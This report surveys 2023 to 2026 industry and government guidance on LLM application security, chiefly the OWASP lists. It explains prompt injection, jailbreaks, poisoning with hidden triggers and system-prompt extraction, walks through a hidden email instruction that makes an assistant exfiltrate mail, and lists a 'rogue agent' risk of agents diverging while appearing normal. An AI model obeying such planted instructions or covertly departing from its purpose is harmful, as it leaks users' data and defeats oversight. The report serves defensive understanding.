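# Industry and standards guidance on securing LLM applications, 2023 to 2025, compared with the research

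## What an LLM application is and how it can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes a sequence of text and predicts what comes next, one small piece (a token) at a time. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the output. Examples include customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and programs that sort job applications. Since 2023, security communities, governments, standards bodies and AI companies have published a lot of advice on securing this software. Much of it deals with the fact that the model receives its instructions and the data it has to process as one piece of text, a weakness that older software does not have in quite the same form.

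### The parts of an application

The model is usually the part of an application that its developer controls least. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), describes the common arrangement in which a few general models support many different applications, and different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the software on top.

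The developer does control the text around the model. The model reads a single stream of text, called the context window. The system prompt comes near the start and contains the developer's standing instructions, which users normally do not see. In an email assistant, the system prompt might specify whose mailbox this is, what tone to write in and what never to send. The user's request comes after the system prompt.

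Many applications then add text from documents to the context window, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Prompt Injection Attacks in Large Language Models and AI Agent Systems* (Gulyamov, Gulyamov and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into steps. The software converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and stores the lists in a database. It converts each incoming question the same way, finds the documents with the closest numbers and copies their text into the context window. Some applications also keep a memory of notes from earlier sessions, which the software puts back into the context window later.

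Tools are functions outside the model, such as "search the mailbox" or "send a message". Many applications connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic launched in November 2024. A model cannot run a tool itself, so it produces text that names the tool and gives its inputs, and ordinary program code carries out the call. A programmer can therefore always add a check between the model's output and the action.

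An application becomes an agent when the model chooses the actions over several steps. NIST describes a loop in which the software prompts the model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function) and includes the result in the next prompt, until the task is done. Outside text can then enter the context window in the middle of a task, after the user has stopped watching, and a bad output can lead to a harmful action. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

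### One channel for instructions and data

Web developers met a related problem decades ago. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever name the visitor types into a command in SQL, the language of database queries. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database may run it. This is SQL injection, and it has a cure, the parameterised query. The developer writes the command with a gap in it:

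`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`

The database treats the command as code and whatever fills the gap as a value to compare, so nothing in the value can change the command. If a visitor types SQL, the database searches for a customer whose name matches that text.

An LLM has no such gap between instructions and data. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that inside a model there is neither data nor instruction, only the "next token". The model predicts that token from the system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's email alike. Developers can put markers between these parts, but the markers are also tokens, and Gulyamov and colleagues point out that persuasive text further down can override them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that models resolve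 conflicting instructions using learned heuristics, not hard constraints. Such a heuristic may work 99 times in 100, which makes it less reliable than a parameterised query, which works every time.

Sources disagree on how far to take the comparison with SQL injection. NIST calls prompt injection and SQL injection similar. David C accepts that they look alike but considers the comparison dangerous, because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equally complete fix. David C prefers the old idea of a confused deputy, a program with privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", so the realistic aim is to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. The two positions differ little in practice, since NIST also suggests that designers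 assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted input. Researchers have proposed designs that restore some of the missing separation between instructions and data in the software around the model.

### The attacks and their names

Prompt injection is input that makes the model act in ways the developer did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in content the model will read, such as a web page, a file or an email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat. Until then, according to the paper, the usual assumption was that the user was the one prompting the model. An attacker who can plant text needs no access to the application, and the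 victim is often the application's user.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) illustrates prompt injection with a recruiter's tool. The tool gives the model a trusted prompt asking it to assess a candidate, and attaches the candidate's CV as untrusted data. A sentence in the CV addressed to the model can make it praise the candidate instead of assessing them.

A jailbreak is input meant to make a model break its safety rules, typically to get content it was trained to refuse. Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is separate from direct prompt injection. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, treat the two terms as common names for the same attack and use "prompt injection" because it describes the mechanism. Gulyamov and colleagues also equate direct injection with jailbreaking, but report that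 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes community-written security guidance, distinguishes them. Natanzi and Tang write that a jailbreak can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. NIST's glossary defines jailbreaks as a kind of direct attack by the user, but NIST's chapter on indirect injection also lists jailbreaking as a technique.

Sources that distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking use different criteria. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes them by the adversary's objective, and adds that in a jailbreak the adversary is typically the user. *SoK* (2026), which proposes an attack atlas called PIAtlas, has the clearest test. It requires an injection to have a trusted instruction to override. Getting a translation tool to write program code is therefore an injection, even though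 it breaks no safety rule. A trick question to a model with no system prompt can be a jailbreak but not an injection.

This distinction affects which controls look relevant. Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain content, but forwarding an email is a normal task for an email assistant. A product could therefore score very well on jailbreak tests and still forward a user's emails to an attacker.

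NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. An adversary can do this by buying lapsed web domains that a public dataset still points to and putting new content there. The poisoned model may misbehave only when a particular trigger phrase appears, which makes the fault hard to find. Writers also use "poisoning" for attacks on a RAG document store or an assistant's memory, which involve no training. Natanzi and Tang warn that the single word is insufficient for this reason. Checking the training data will not catch a bad document uploaded to a RAG store after training.

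Information leakage has the same difficulty. Private text can leak from traces of training data in the model's weights, or from the context window, document stores, logs, memories and tool results. Natanzi and Tang observe that each source needs its own defence, because protecting memorised training data will not help if the document search returns files that the user has no right to see. The system prompt can leak too. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of the prompts for certain pairs of model and dataset. How much this matters depends on whether the prompt contains secrets such as passwords.

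The usual measure of all this is the attack success rate. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for agents, pairs ordinary user tasks with attacker's goals and computes:

attack success rate = pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal ÷ all pairs tested

It also records how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, and how many it completes correctly under attack. The attack success rate means little without those figures, because an agent that does nothing scores zero. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found a mild form of this problem. With the default system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero, but the transcripts showed that it often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. The experimenters switched to a system prompt that told the model to act without asking for clarification.

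The same paper counts success in two ways. The strict count requires the attacker's complete goal with the correct details, while the relaxed count also includes failed attempts, such as a call to the right tool with a wrong address. Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success. If one message works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of twenty messages works with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are seldom fully independent, but an attacker can easily send many emails.

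### An email assistant receives a hostile message

Suppose an assistant can read its user's mailbox and send mail, and the user asks it to go through the new messages and deal with them. One message, from a stranger, looks like a routine enquiry but also contains text that a human reader will not notice. This text instructs the model to find a confidential message and send it to an outside address. The stranger needs only the user's email address to mount this attack. The table shows the stages of the attack, from the message's arrival to the aftermath.

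| Point | What happens | Where a control could act |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The message lands in the mailbox | Screen senders; strip text that a human reader cannot see |
| Entry | The application copies the message into the context window | Run a filter over it; mark it as data |
| Prediction | The model reads the whole stream and produces its next output | Train the model, or word the system prompt, to favour the developer's instructions |
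| Reading | The output asks for a search of the mailbox | Limit which messages the assistant can open for this task |
| Sending | The output asks to mail the result to the outside address | Check the recipient against a fixed rule; ask the user to approve; withhold the tool |
| Memory | The assistant saves notes, perhaps with the planted text among them | Keep text from strangers out of memory |
| Aftermath | The mail has gone and the user sees an ordinary summary | Log every tool call; raise an alarm; cut off access |

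Filters, markers and training lower the chance that the model follows injected instructions. Limits on its tools work even after it has followed them, and David C wants designers to concentrate on such safeguards, which do not themselves depend on an LLM. David C considers blocking known phrases a poor substitute because an attacker can keep rephrasing, but is more hopeful about monitoring logs. Attackers will probably need to refine their attack, and failed tool calls may reveal them early.

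David C also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A stranger has no right to search the mailbox, so an assistant reading a stranger's message has none either. The rule would stop this attack, but it would also stop the assistant from looking up last month's correspondence to answer a genuine enquiry, which is roughly what the user wanted it to do.

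Attacks may also be more likely to succeed when the user's request leaves more to the agent, as "Deal with my new messages" does. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks to test defences, sorted banking tasks by how much the user left to the agent. Against the model Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, the attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases where the user left the action open and in 13.9% where the user specified everything.

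The same weakness can have other consequences. NIST describes an injected instruction that makes an email assistant send similar malicious messages to everyone in the user's contact list, so that the attack spreads as a worm. Gulyamov and colleagues report that in September 2024, attackers' instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory persisted across chat sessions.

### Kinds of guidance and kinds of evidence

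Published guidance comes in several forms, and critics often fault one form for lacking what another provides. A risk list is written for software developers, and it names the most serious dangers and suggests remedies. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications (OWASP, 2026) is one such list, with rankings, attack scenarios and mappings to other frameworks. Kiribuchi and colleagues find the OWASP approach clear and practical, but of limited help on what an attacker must be able to do.

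An attack taxonomy sorts attacks by goal, method or the access they require. NIST publishes one, and the US non-profit MITRE publishes another, ATLAS, which links techniques to documented cases. Taxonomies can be hard to follow. For example, Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that NIST's lists model poisoning under three different identifiers. NIST also deliberately does not cover how an organisation should decide what to do about the attacks. MITRE's related Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the underlying flaws in software. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches prompt injection to several older CWE entries, including SQL injection, and to a newer entry specifically for prompt injection.

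Control catalogues start with measures that an organisation can select and assign to somebody. A formal standard states requirements that an organisation can claim to meet. David C's advice follows the headings of one such standard, from the European standards body ETSI. Company frameworks set out how an AI developer or a software vendor thinks security should be handled. They may draw on evidence that only the company has, but the company usually has a product to sell.

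Experiments can show that a control changes the outcome under stated conditions, but not how it would perform against attacks that nobody tried. In *AutoDojo*'s tests of the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a filter named PIGuard cut the success rate of a fixed attack to 0.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks generated by the benchmark itself still succeeded in 8.2% of cases. NIST cautions more generally that evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could do.

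Arguments from design theory rest on the structure of a system. If no path leads from a stranger's message to the sending tool, no wording of the message can trigger that tool, provided that the programmers followed the design. Such arguments can't show whether people would put up with the resulting assistant. Incident records show that an attack happened outside a laboratory and sometimes what damage it did, but they omit attacks that nobody noticed or reported. Surveys record what practitioners fear and what they say they do. Those fears don't always match the incident records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported in August 2026 that practitioners had again put prompt injection first on OWASP's list, although relatively few incidents had been recorded.

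## The OWASP risk lists and how they were made

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications takes its format from an older OWASP list of web application risks, which Jeff Williams first wrote in 2001. Steve Wilson, who leads the LLM project, describes how the newer list began in an O'Reilly book chapter, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. In the spring of 2023, Wilson was collecting research papers and blog posts on LLM security and using ChatGPT to summarise them. Wilson then gave ChatGPT a few entries from the web list and asked it to draft a Top 10 for LLMs in a similar format. Wilson sent the draft to Williams without mentioning that it was mostly machine-generated, and Williams was encouraging.

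A much larger group produced the list that OWASP published. According to OWASP (2023), nearly 500 experts took part, more than 125 of them actively. The contributors came from AI companies, security companies, cloud providers, hardware makers and universities. They brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats and cut the list to ten over several rounds of voting. Sub-teams then worked on the ten entries, and OWASP put the text out for public review.

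OWASP released version 1.0 of its LLM risk list on 1 August 2023 and version 1.1 on 16 October 2023. The 2025 edition came out on 18 November 2024 and the 2026 edition on 3 August 2026. All four come from what is now OWASP's GenAI Security Project. OWASP's other flagship AI project, the AI Exchange, has its own guidance.

### Ranks and names in each edition

The table shows each risk's rank in each edition. Where OWASP renamed a risk, the older name appears beside the rank. A dash means the risk had no entry of its own.

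| Risk | 2023 (version 1.1) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5 (Supply Chain Vulnerabilities) | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 3 (Training Data Poisoning) | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 4 (Model Denial of Service) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 (Overreliance) | 9 | 7 |
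| Hidden Context Exposure | – | 7 (System Prompt Leakage) | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 (Insecure Output Handling) | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure Plugin Design | 7 | – | – |
| Model Theft | 10 | – | – |

Prompt injection is the only risk that has kept its rank throughout, but OWASP has changed its definition. In 2023 OWASP treated direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing, but in the 2025 edition, OWASP (2024) made jailbreaking one form of prompt injection. The 2025 definition also doesn't require an attacker. OWASP gives the example of a company that puts an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction asks an LLM to improve a CV for the job, and the LLM follows it.

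Two of the 2025 entries were new. OWASP added System Prompt Leakage because contributors had asked for it and because incidents had shown that developers could not rely on system prompts staying secret. The 2023 list had included this attack as a scenario under prompt injection, in which an attacker asks the model to repeat its system prompt and uses the answer to plan a subtler attack. OWASP added Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in response to requests for guidance on RAG. In 2023 it had discussed embeddings, the lists of numbers that RAG uses to find documents, under training data poisoning.

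Model Denial of Service became Unbounded Consumption, which covers unexpected bills as well as outages and includes some of the old Model Theft entry. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang points out that the new entry begins with exhausted resources and rising costs, then moves on to attackers who copy a model by querying it. Insecure Plugin Design no longer has its own entry, but its subject is covered under Excessive Agency, where OWASP uses "extensions" for what vendors call tools, skills or plugins. The 2025 text on output handling still explains how that risk differs from Overreliance, a name OWASP had just retired.

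rharang's larger complaint is that the categories overlap. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses could, in rharang's view, be divided among prompt injection, excessive agency and supply chain, and OWASP somewhat confuses indirect prompt injection with data poisoning. rharang would call it poisoning if someone adds junk to a document store so that the system repeats it, and prompt injection if the aim is to control the output directly and precisely. The criticism matters for anyone who uses the ranks to set priorities. A hostile document in a RAG store could count towards any of three or four entries, and where contributors choose to count it affects which entry looks most serious.

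The 2026 edition kept all ten categories and changed the order of eight. Unbounded Consumption rose furthest, by four places. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the edition by the security vendor Invicti, OWASP now frames this risk as a difference in cost between attacker and defender. An attacker spends almost nothing on a request that makes a reasoning model work for a long time or sets off a chain of tool calls. Limiting the number of requests therefore works poorly, so OWASP calls for token-based limits, spending caps, and circuit breakers that stop a runaway agent.

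Misinformation moved up two places and changed in meaning. In 2025 OWASP was mostly concerned with users who trust fluent answers too much. By 2026 a model's output might go straight into a tool call or program code without anyone reading it first. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a critical vulnerability that doesn't exist, and an engineer who spends three hours looking for it. An agent with write access to the production system could act on the same false report.

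OWASP also widened several entries that fell in rank. Supply Chain now includes misplaced trust in artefacts such as downloaded model files, and Data and Model Poisoning now includes tampering with fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. ReversingLabs, another vendor, puts misinformation sixth and unbounded consumption seventh in its article on the 2026 list, but SC Media, which produced its summary in partnership with OWASP, lists them in the order shown in the table.

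OWASP renamed System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure because the system prompt is only one part of the context window that users do not see. The new entry also covers developer instructions, tool descriptions, and policy text retrieved from a document store. OWASP treats exposure mainly as a way to make other attacks worse. For example, an attacker who knows the names and inputs of an assistant's tools can write a more precise injection. But a password in the context window is a leak in its own right. Severity therefore ranges from informative to critical, depending on what the attacker can do next.

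For this entry, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers can discover hidden context, to keep passwords and access tokens out of it, and never to rely on it alone to enforce a permission. This clarifies the 2025 edition, which advised developers to "conceal system preamble" under Sensitive Information Disclosure, although its opening letter warned that they could not assume prompts were secret. The two statements are compatible if concealment is a minor precaution, but a developer who read only the advice to conceal the preamble could easily have relied on concealment for security.

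### Recommended controls

#### Prompt injection

In 2023 OWASP listed five measures against prompt injection. The first was least privilege, which means giving the model only the access its task needs. The second was to ask the user for approval before privileged operations such as sending or deleting email. The others were to separate and label outside content, to treat the model as an untrusted user, and to check its inputs and outputs by hand periodically. OWASP also gave a warning about the approval step that the 2025 list omits: a compromised model sits between the application and the user, and may hide or alter information before the user sees it. The user may then approve an action based on a false description.

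The 2025 edition has seven measures:

1. Define the model's role and limits in the system prompt, and tell it to ignore attempts to change its core instructions.
2. Specify an output format and use ordinary program code to check that the output follows it.
3. Filter inputs and outputs, both by searching for forbidden strings and by judging meaning. For RAG, also check whether the retrieved text is relevant, whether the answer rests on it and whether the answer fits the question.
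4. Give the application its own access tokens, keep the privileged functions in code and restrict the model to the least access it needs.
5. Require human approval for high-risk actions.
6. Separate outside content and mark it clearly as untrusted.
7. Run regular attack simulations that treat the model as an untrusted user.

OWASP does not describe these measures as ranked, but the list now puts the wording of the system prompt first and least privilege fourth. The first measure depends on the model obeying an instruction, which a successful injection prevents. Elsewhere in the document, under Sensitive Information Disclosure, OWASP notes that a model may not honour restrictions in the system prompt and that prompt injection could bypass them.

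According to ReversingLabs, Wilson recalled that when the list first appeared, people had only a general sense of how the models worked, and prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid if they took enough care. Wilson now says that this was wrong and that prompt injection is as unavoidable as death and taxes. He says model developers keep improving resistance to manipulation, but attackers' techniques are improving faster.

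OWASP's text suggests that the project gave up the SQL comparison early. By October 2023, version 1.1 already explained that LLMs do not separate instructions from external data, and concluded that there was "no fool-proof prevention within the LLM". That was two years before David C's post for the National Cyber Security Centre warned developers against the comparison. The 2025 edition was, if anything, a little less definite, calling it "unclear" whether foolproof prevention exists. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that the previous edition still held out some hope of a model that would resist being fooled. The measures at the top of the 2025 list lend this some support, but neither earlier edition promised such a model.

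According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP considers it most effective to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. In 2026 OWASP made this its main design rule and widened the entry to cover instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and injections that persist in an assistant's memory or a RAG store.

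#### Sensitive information disclosure

In its 2025 guidance on sensitive information, OWASP advises developers to remove or mask private data before training and to screen inputs for it. It recommends least-privilege access for both users and the process, and few outside data sources for the model. OWASP also wants developers to teach users what not to type in, publish clear rules on keeping and deleting data, and let people opt out of having their data used for training. It says error messages should not reveal how the system is set up.

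The remaining recommendations in OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* are more technical. Federated learning trains a model on data that stays on separate servers. Differential privacy adds random noise so that an attacker cannot easily work out any individual's data. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data while it remains encrypted. Tokenisation here means replacing sensitive values with stand-ins.

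A developer who rents a finished model can do little with several of these measures. Federated learning, for example, protects training data but does not stop a customer-service bot from retrieving the wrong customer's file. Preventing that requires access controls, which are ordinary software engineering. OWASP seems to have recognised that its list mixed easy steps with hard ones, because the 2026 edition arranges the measures in tiers that an organisation can adopt gradually.

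#### Excessive agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces excessive agency to three causes and gives an example of each. An agent has excessive functionality if it needs to read documents but its tool can also delete them. It has excessive permissions if a tool that only reads a database logs in with an account that can also change records. It has excessive autonomy if it deletes a user's documents without asking. The definition applies whatever caused the model's bad output, whether an injection, a vague request or the model's own mistake.

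The entry lists eight preventive controls. The first four give the agent fewer tools, fewer functions in each tool, narrow tools in place of open-ended ones, and fewer permissions on other systems. For example, an application that has to write a file should have a tool that writes files, because a tool that runs any shell command could do almost anything on the machine. The fifth is to carry out each action with the permissions of the user who asked for it, and the sixth is to have a person approve high-impact actions. The seventh is to make the downstream system check every request against its own policy, so that the LLM never decides which actions are allowed. The eighth is general secure coding and testing.

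OWASP lists two further measures separately because they only limit damage. Logging helps a security team notice unwanted actions, and rate limits slow those actions so the team has time to notice them.

OWASP's main example resembles the email assistant described earlier, but this assistant only needs to summarise incoming mail. It can send mail only because the chosen plugin includes that function. OWASP offers three ways to prevent the same attack: a plugin that can only read mail, a login to the mail service with read-only permission, or a rule that the user must review each draft and press "send". The first two work whatever the model does, but they suit only an assistant that doesn't need to send mail. For an assistant that answers mail, only the user's review remains, and the user may get tired of reviewing drafts.

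The 2026 edition repeats the advice to minimise tools, their functions and their permissions, and refers readers to OWASP's separate list for agents. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, criticised the entry's rise to third place. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting that agency makes the system less capable and less secure. Maccherone agrees with OWASP's principle but expects security teams to respond by adding more gates and approval steps, which he says cannot work well because an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs. He would put the effort into detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt.

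Maccherone's point about approving behaviour in advance is fair, but most of OWASP's controls do not require it. A read-only login, for example, prevents even deletions that nobody foresaw. Hayes similarly argues that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not, and that an agent with access to one record can do far less harm than one with access to the whole database. Maccherone's objection is stronger for a repair agent, which would still need permission to change things.

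#### Improper output handling

This entry covers what the surrounding software does with the model's text. If a program passes that text directly to a system shell, anyone who can influence the model can run commands on the machine. If a web page displays the text unchecked, any JavaScript in it may run in the reader's browser, a flaw known as cross-site scripting.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* lists seven controls. Developers should validate the model's output as they would any user's input, and follow OWASP's existing standard for application security. They should encode output so that a browser displays code instead of running it, and choose the encoding to suit the destination, since a web page and a database need different ones. They should use parameterised queries whenever model output goes into a database. They should also set a content security policy, which limits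 the scripts a browser may run, and monitor for unusual outputs. The 2023 edition included only the validation, the existing standard and the general advice on encoding.

These established techniques work on model output for the same reason they work on other untrusted text. A parameterised query, for example, protects the database even when a prompt injection has already influenced the model.

The entry on output handling fell from second to tenth over three editions while its scope grew. In 2026 OWASP added terminals and programmers' editors, which may obey control codes hidden in the text they display. It also added programs that automatically fetch whatever the output links to. An injection can exploit this by making the model insert an image whose web address contains a summary of the conversation. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends the address, including the summary,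 to the attacker's server. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped because others had become more urgent, "not because output handling got safe".

### How much the vote can show

The project revised the 2023 list through brainstorming sessions, voting and feedback from practitioners. In an article that Malware News reposted, Wilson reported more than 100 responses to a survey on the next list. About 75% came from people who were new or were moving from following the project to taking part. Wilson also promised "a significant new focus on data gathering". Neither the letter that opens the 2025 edition nor the introduction to version 1.1 includes vote totals or a scoring rule, so a reader cannot tell whether second place was a clear result or nearly a tie.

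Under the 2026 edition's stated rule, the vote counts for three-quarters of an entry's position, and the 6,639 incidents that the project could classify count for the remaining quarter. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years the project had enough data to influence the decision. The leaders kept most of the weight on the vote because one noisy year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

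A simple calculation shows how much this protects the vote. Suppose that each risk gets a score from 0 to 1 for votes (V) and another for incidents (I):

combined score = 0.75 × V + 0.25 × I

With the vote weighted at 0.75 and incidents at 0.25, a risk with the highest vote and no incidents scores 0.75. A risk with the highest incident score needs a vote score above two-thirds to rank higher, because 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 is about 0.75. These scores are hypothetical, and OWASP may use a different scale, but the real results appear to follow the same pattern. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, and it gained only two places.

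OWASP attributes the first of these gaps to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This may well be right, but the count would also be low if victims failed to notice injections, if databases classified them by their consequences, or if attackers preferred easier methods. The explanation also means that the incident data cannot count against the vote, since a high count would have confirmed the first rank and a low count is attributed to defense. In Patel's more cautious reading, the vote measures what practitioners worry about and the incident data measure what has caused harm, so the two need not match.

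Expert consensus has its uses. In 2023, Wilson recalls, the risks were purely theoretical, so nobody could have based a list on incidents. Voters can also respond within one edition to a change in how people build software, as they did with RAG. And if people from cloud providers, universities and security companies all recognise a problem in their own systems, it is probably not specific to one product.

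Consensus cannot show how often an attack happens or how much harm it does. The participants are volunteers, so the result reflects who chose to take part. By 2024 many of them had presumably been using the 2023 list at work for a year, so some of the agreement between editions may come from the earlier list's influence. Voting on risks also does not test the recommended controls. Sub-teams and the public reviewed those controls, which can catch bad advice, but OWASP did not measure how much each one reduces the success of an attack.

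When OWASP (2024) announced the 2025 edition, it also launched a sponsorship programme to help fund the project, because its parent foundation provided limited resources. The first eleven sponsors, including Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Lakera and HiddenLayer, all sell security products or services. OWASP told prospective sponsors that sponsorship would strengthen their reputation as thought leaders and give them insight into industry trends. OWASP (2026) announced four more sponsors (F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo) and an expanded directory of AI security products. Wilson is also chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security vendor.

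OWASP calls the project industry-neutral, and nothing in these documents indicates that a sponsor bought a rank or a recommendation. Some of the main advice, such as removing a tool the agent does not need, costs nothing. But sponsors and contributors come from the same industry, which benefits when buyers consider AI risks serious and numerous. Readers can learn little about which products work from the ranks, and even less from a vendor's claim to "cover the OWASP Top 10".

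### Documents about agents

The 2025 list covered agents along with everything else. According to Invicti, OWASP first treated agents separately in 2026. The LLM Top 10 covers models used as components inside an application, while the Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers models that act, with tools they can call, memory that lasts between sessions and effects on other systems. CyberSaint's *What Is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* distinguishes more briefly between systems that generate content and systems that take autonomous action.

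A program that summarises a message for its user is a component. If the developer lets it search the mailbox, remember earlier conversations and send replies, it becomes an actor, even if the model and most of the code are the same. The two lists overlap, since Excessive Agency, the third entry on the component list, is entirely about what a model can do. OWASP handles this by adding cross-references to the agentic list from Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption. It also states that neither list is complete alone, so most developers of agents will need both.

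OWASP's work on agents began before this boundary. In February 2025 it published *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, which OWASP describes as the first in a series and as a reference based on threat models. A threat model starts from the parts of a system and asks how an attacker could misuse each of them, so the guide suits people who are designing an agent. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications followed on 9 December 2025, with 2026 in its title. It has these ten entries:

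| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve |
| Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker exploits credentials or permissions that the agent holds or inherits |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent relies on a malicious or compromised tool, model or other component |
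| Unexpected Code Execution | The agent produces or runs code that its operators did not intend |
| Memory and Context Poisoning | False or hostile text in the agent's memory distorts later decisions |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from each other |
| Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People do or approve something harmful because they trust the agent |
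| Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose, perhaps while appearing to work normally |

Several of these are familiar risks applied to a system that can act. Prompt injection often causes goal hijack, and excessive agency makes tool misuse possible. The entries on messages between agents and on cascading failures have no close equivalent in the LLM list, because they need more than one agent or system. The entry on human trust describes how human approval, one of OWASP's own standard controls, can fail.

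Two later documents move from naming risks towards building defences. OWASP published the Agent Control Standard on 1 September 2026, after the standard's developers donated it to the project. In its release, OWASP describes the standard as a step towards runtime enforcement, meaning controls that act while the agent is working. Earlier guidance mostly covered what developers should limit, without specifying how.

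OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published on 10 November 2026, is a guide for people who build and defend agents. It covers system architecture, identity and access, runtime protection, the supply chain and testing, for both single agents and groups of agents. On the day the guide came out, the project website's menu still listed only the 2025 and 2023 editions of the LLM list, so a developer looking there for the current ranks could easily have found the old ones instead.

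## Government guidance and attack taxonomies

Government agencies were already publishing advice on AI security when OWASP released its first list in August 2023. Their advice is all voluntary and addresses a wider audience than OWASP's, including managers who decide whether an organisation should use an AI system. The early documents cover every kind of AI, from image classifiers to chatbots, so the developer of an LLM application has to pick out the parts that apply.

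### Joint advice for builders and operators

On 26 November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development. CISA (2023) reported that 23 cybersecurity organisations had signed the document. The NCSC aimed it mainly at providers who use a hosted model, as most developers of LLM applications do. A law firm's commentary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), quotes the agencies' view that users "do not typically have sufficient visibility and/or expertise" to deal with the risks themselves, which leaves most of the work to the provider.

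The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation. At the design stage, the agencies want staff to understand the threats and work out how someone could attack the system. During development, the provider should check its suppliers and keep records of its data, models and prompts. Before release, it should secure the infrastructure, test the system and prepare an incident plan. After release, it should monitor the system's inputs and behaviour, and treat a major model update as a new version that needs fresh testing.

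One recommendation, which applies directly to agents, is that providers should restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, such as changing files or sending output to another system, and add fail-safes outside the model where necessary. An email assistant, for example, could be limited to a fixed list of recipients. OWASP had given similar advice that August.

SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the guidelines a "curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held precepts. That is fair, though the repetition is partly intended. The overview on the AI Standards Hub's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* page tells providers to use them alongside established practice in cyber security, risk management and incident response. Data scientists shipping their first product could learn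 a good deal from the guidelines, but a team that already follows these practices will learn little from them about hostile text in an email.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It is for organisations that run, on their own premises or in a private cloud, an AI system somebody else developed. The agencies ask them to isolate the system from the rest of the network, verify model files with digital signatures before loading them, protect the weights, require strong authentication for every interface, and log inputs and outputs. A company that only calls a vendor's model over the internet has no weights to protect, so much of this advice applies to its vendor.

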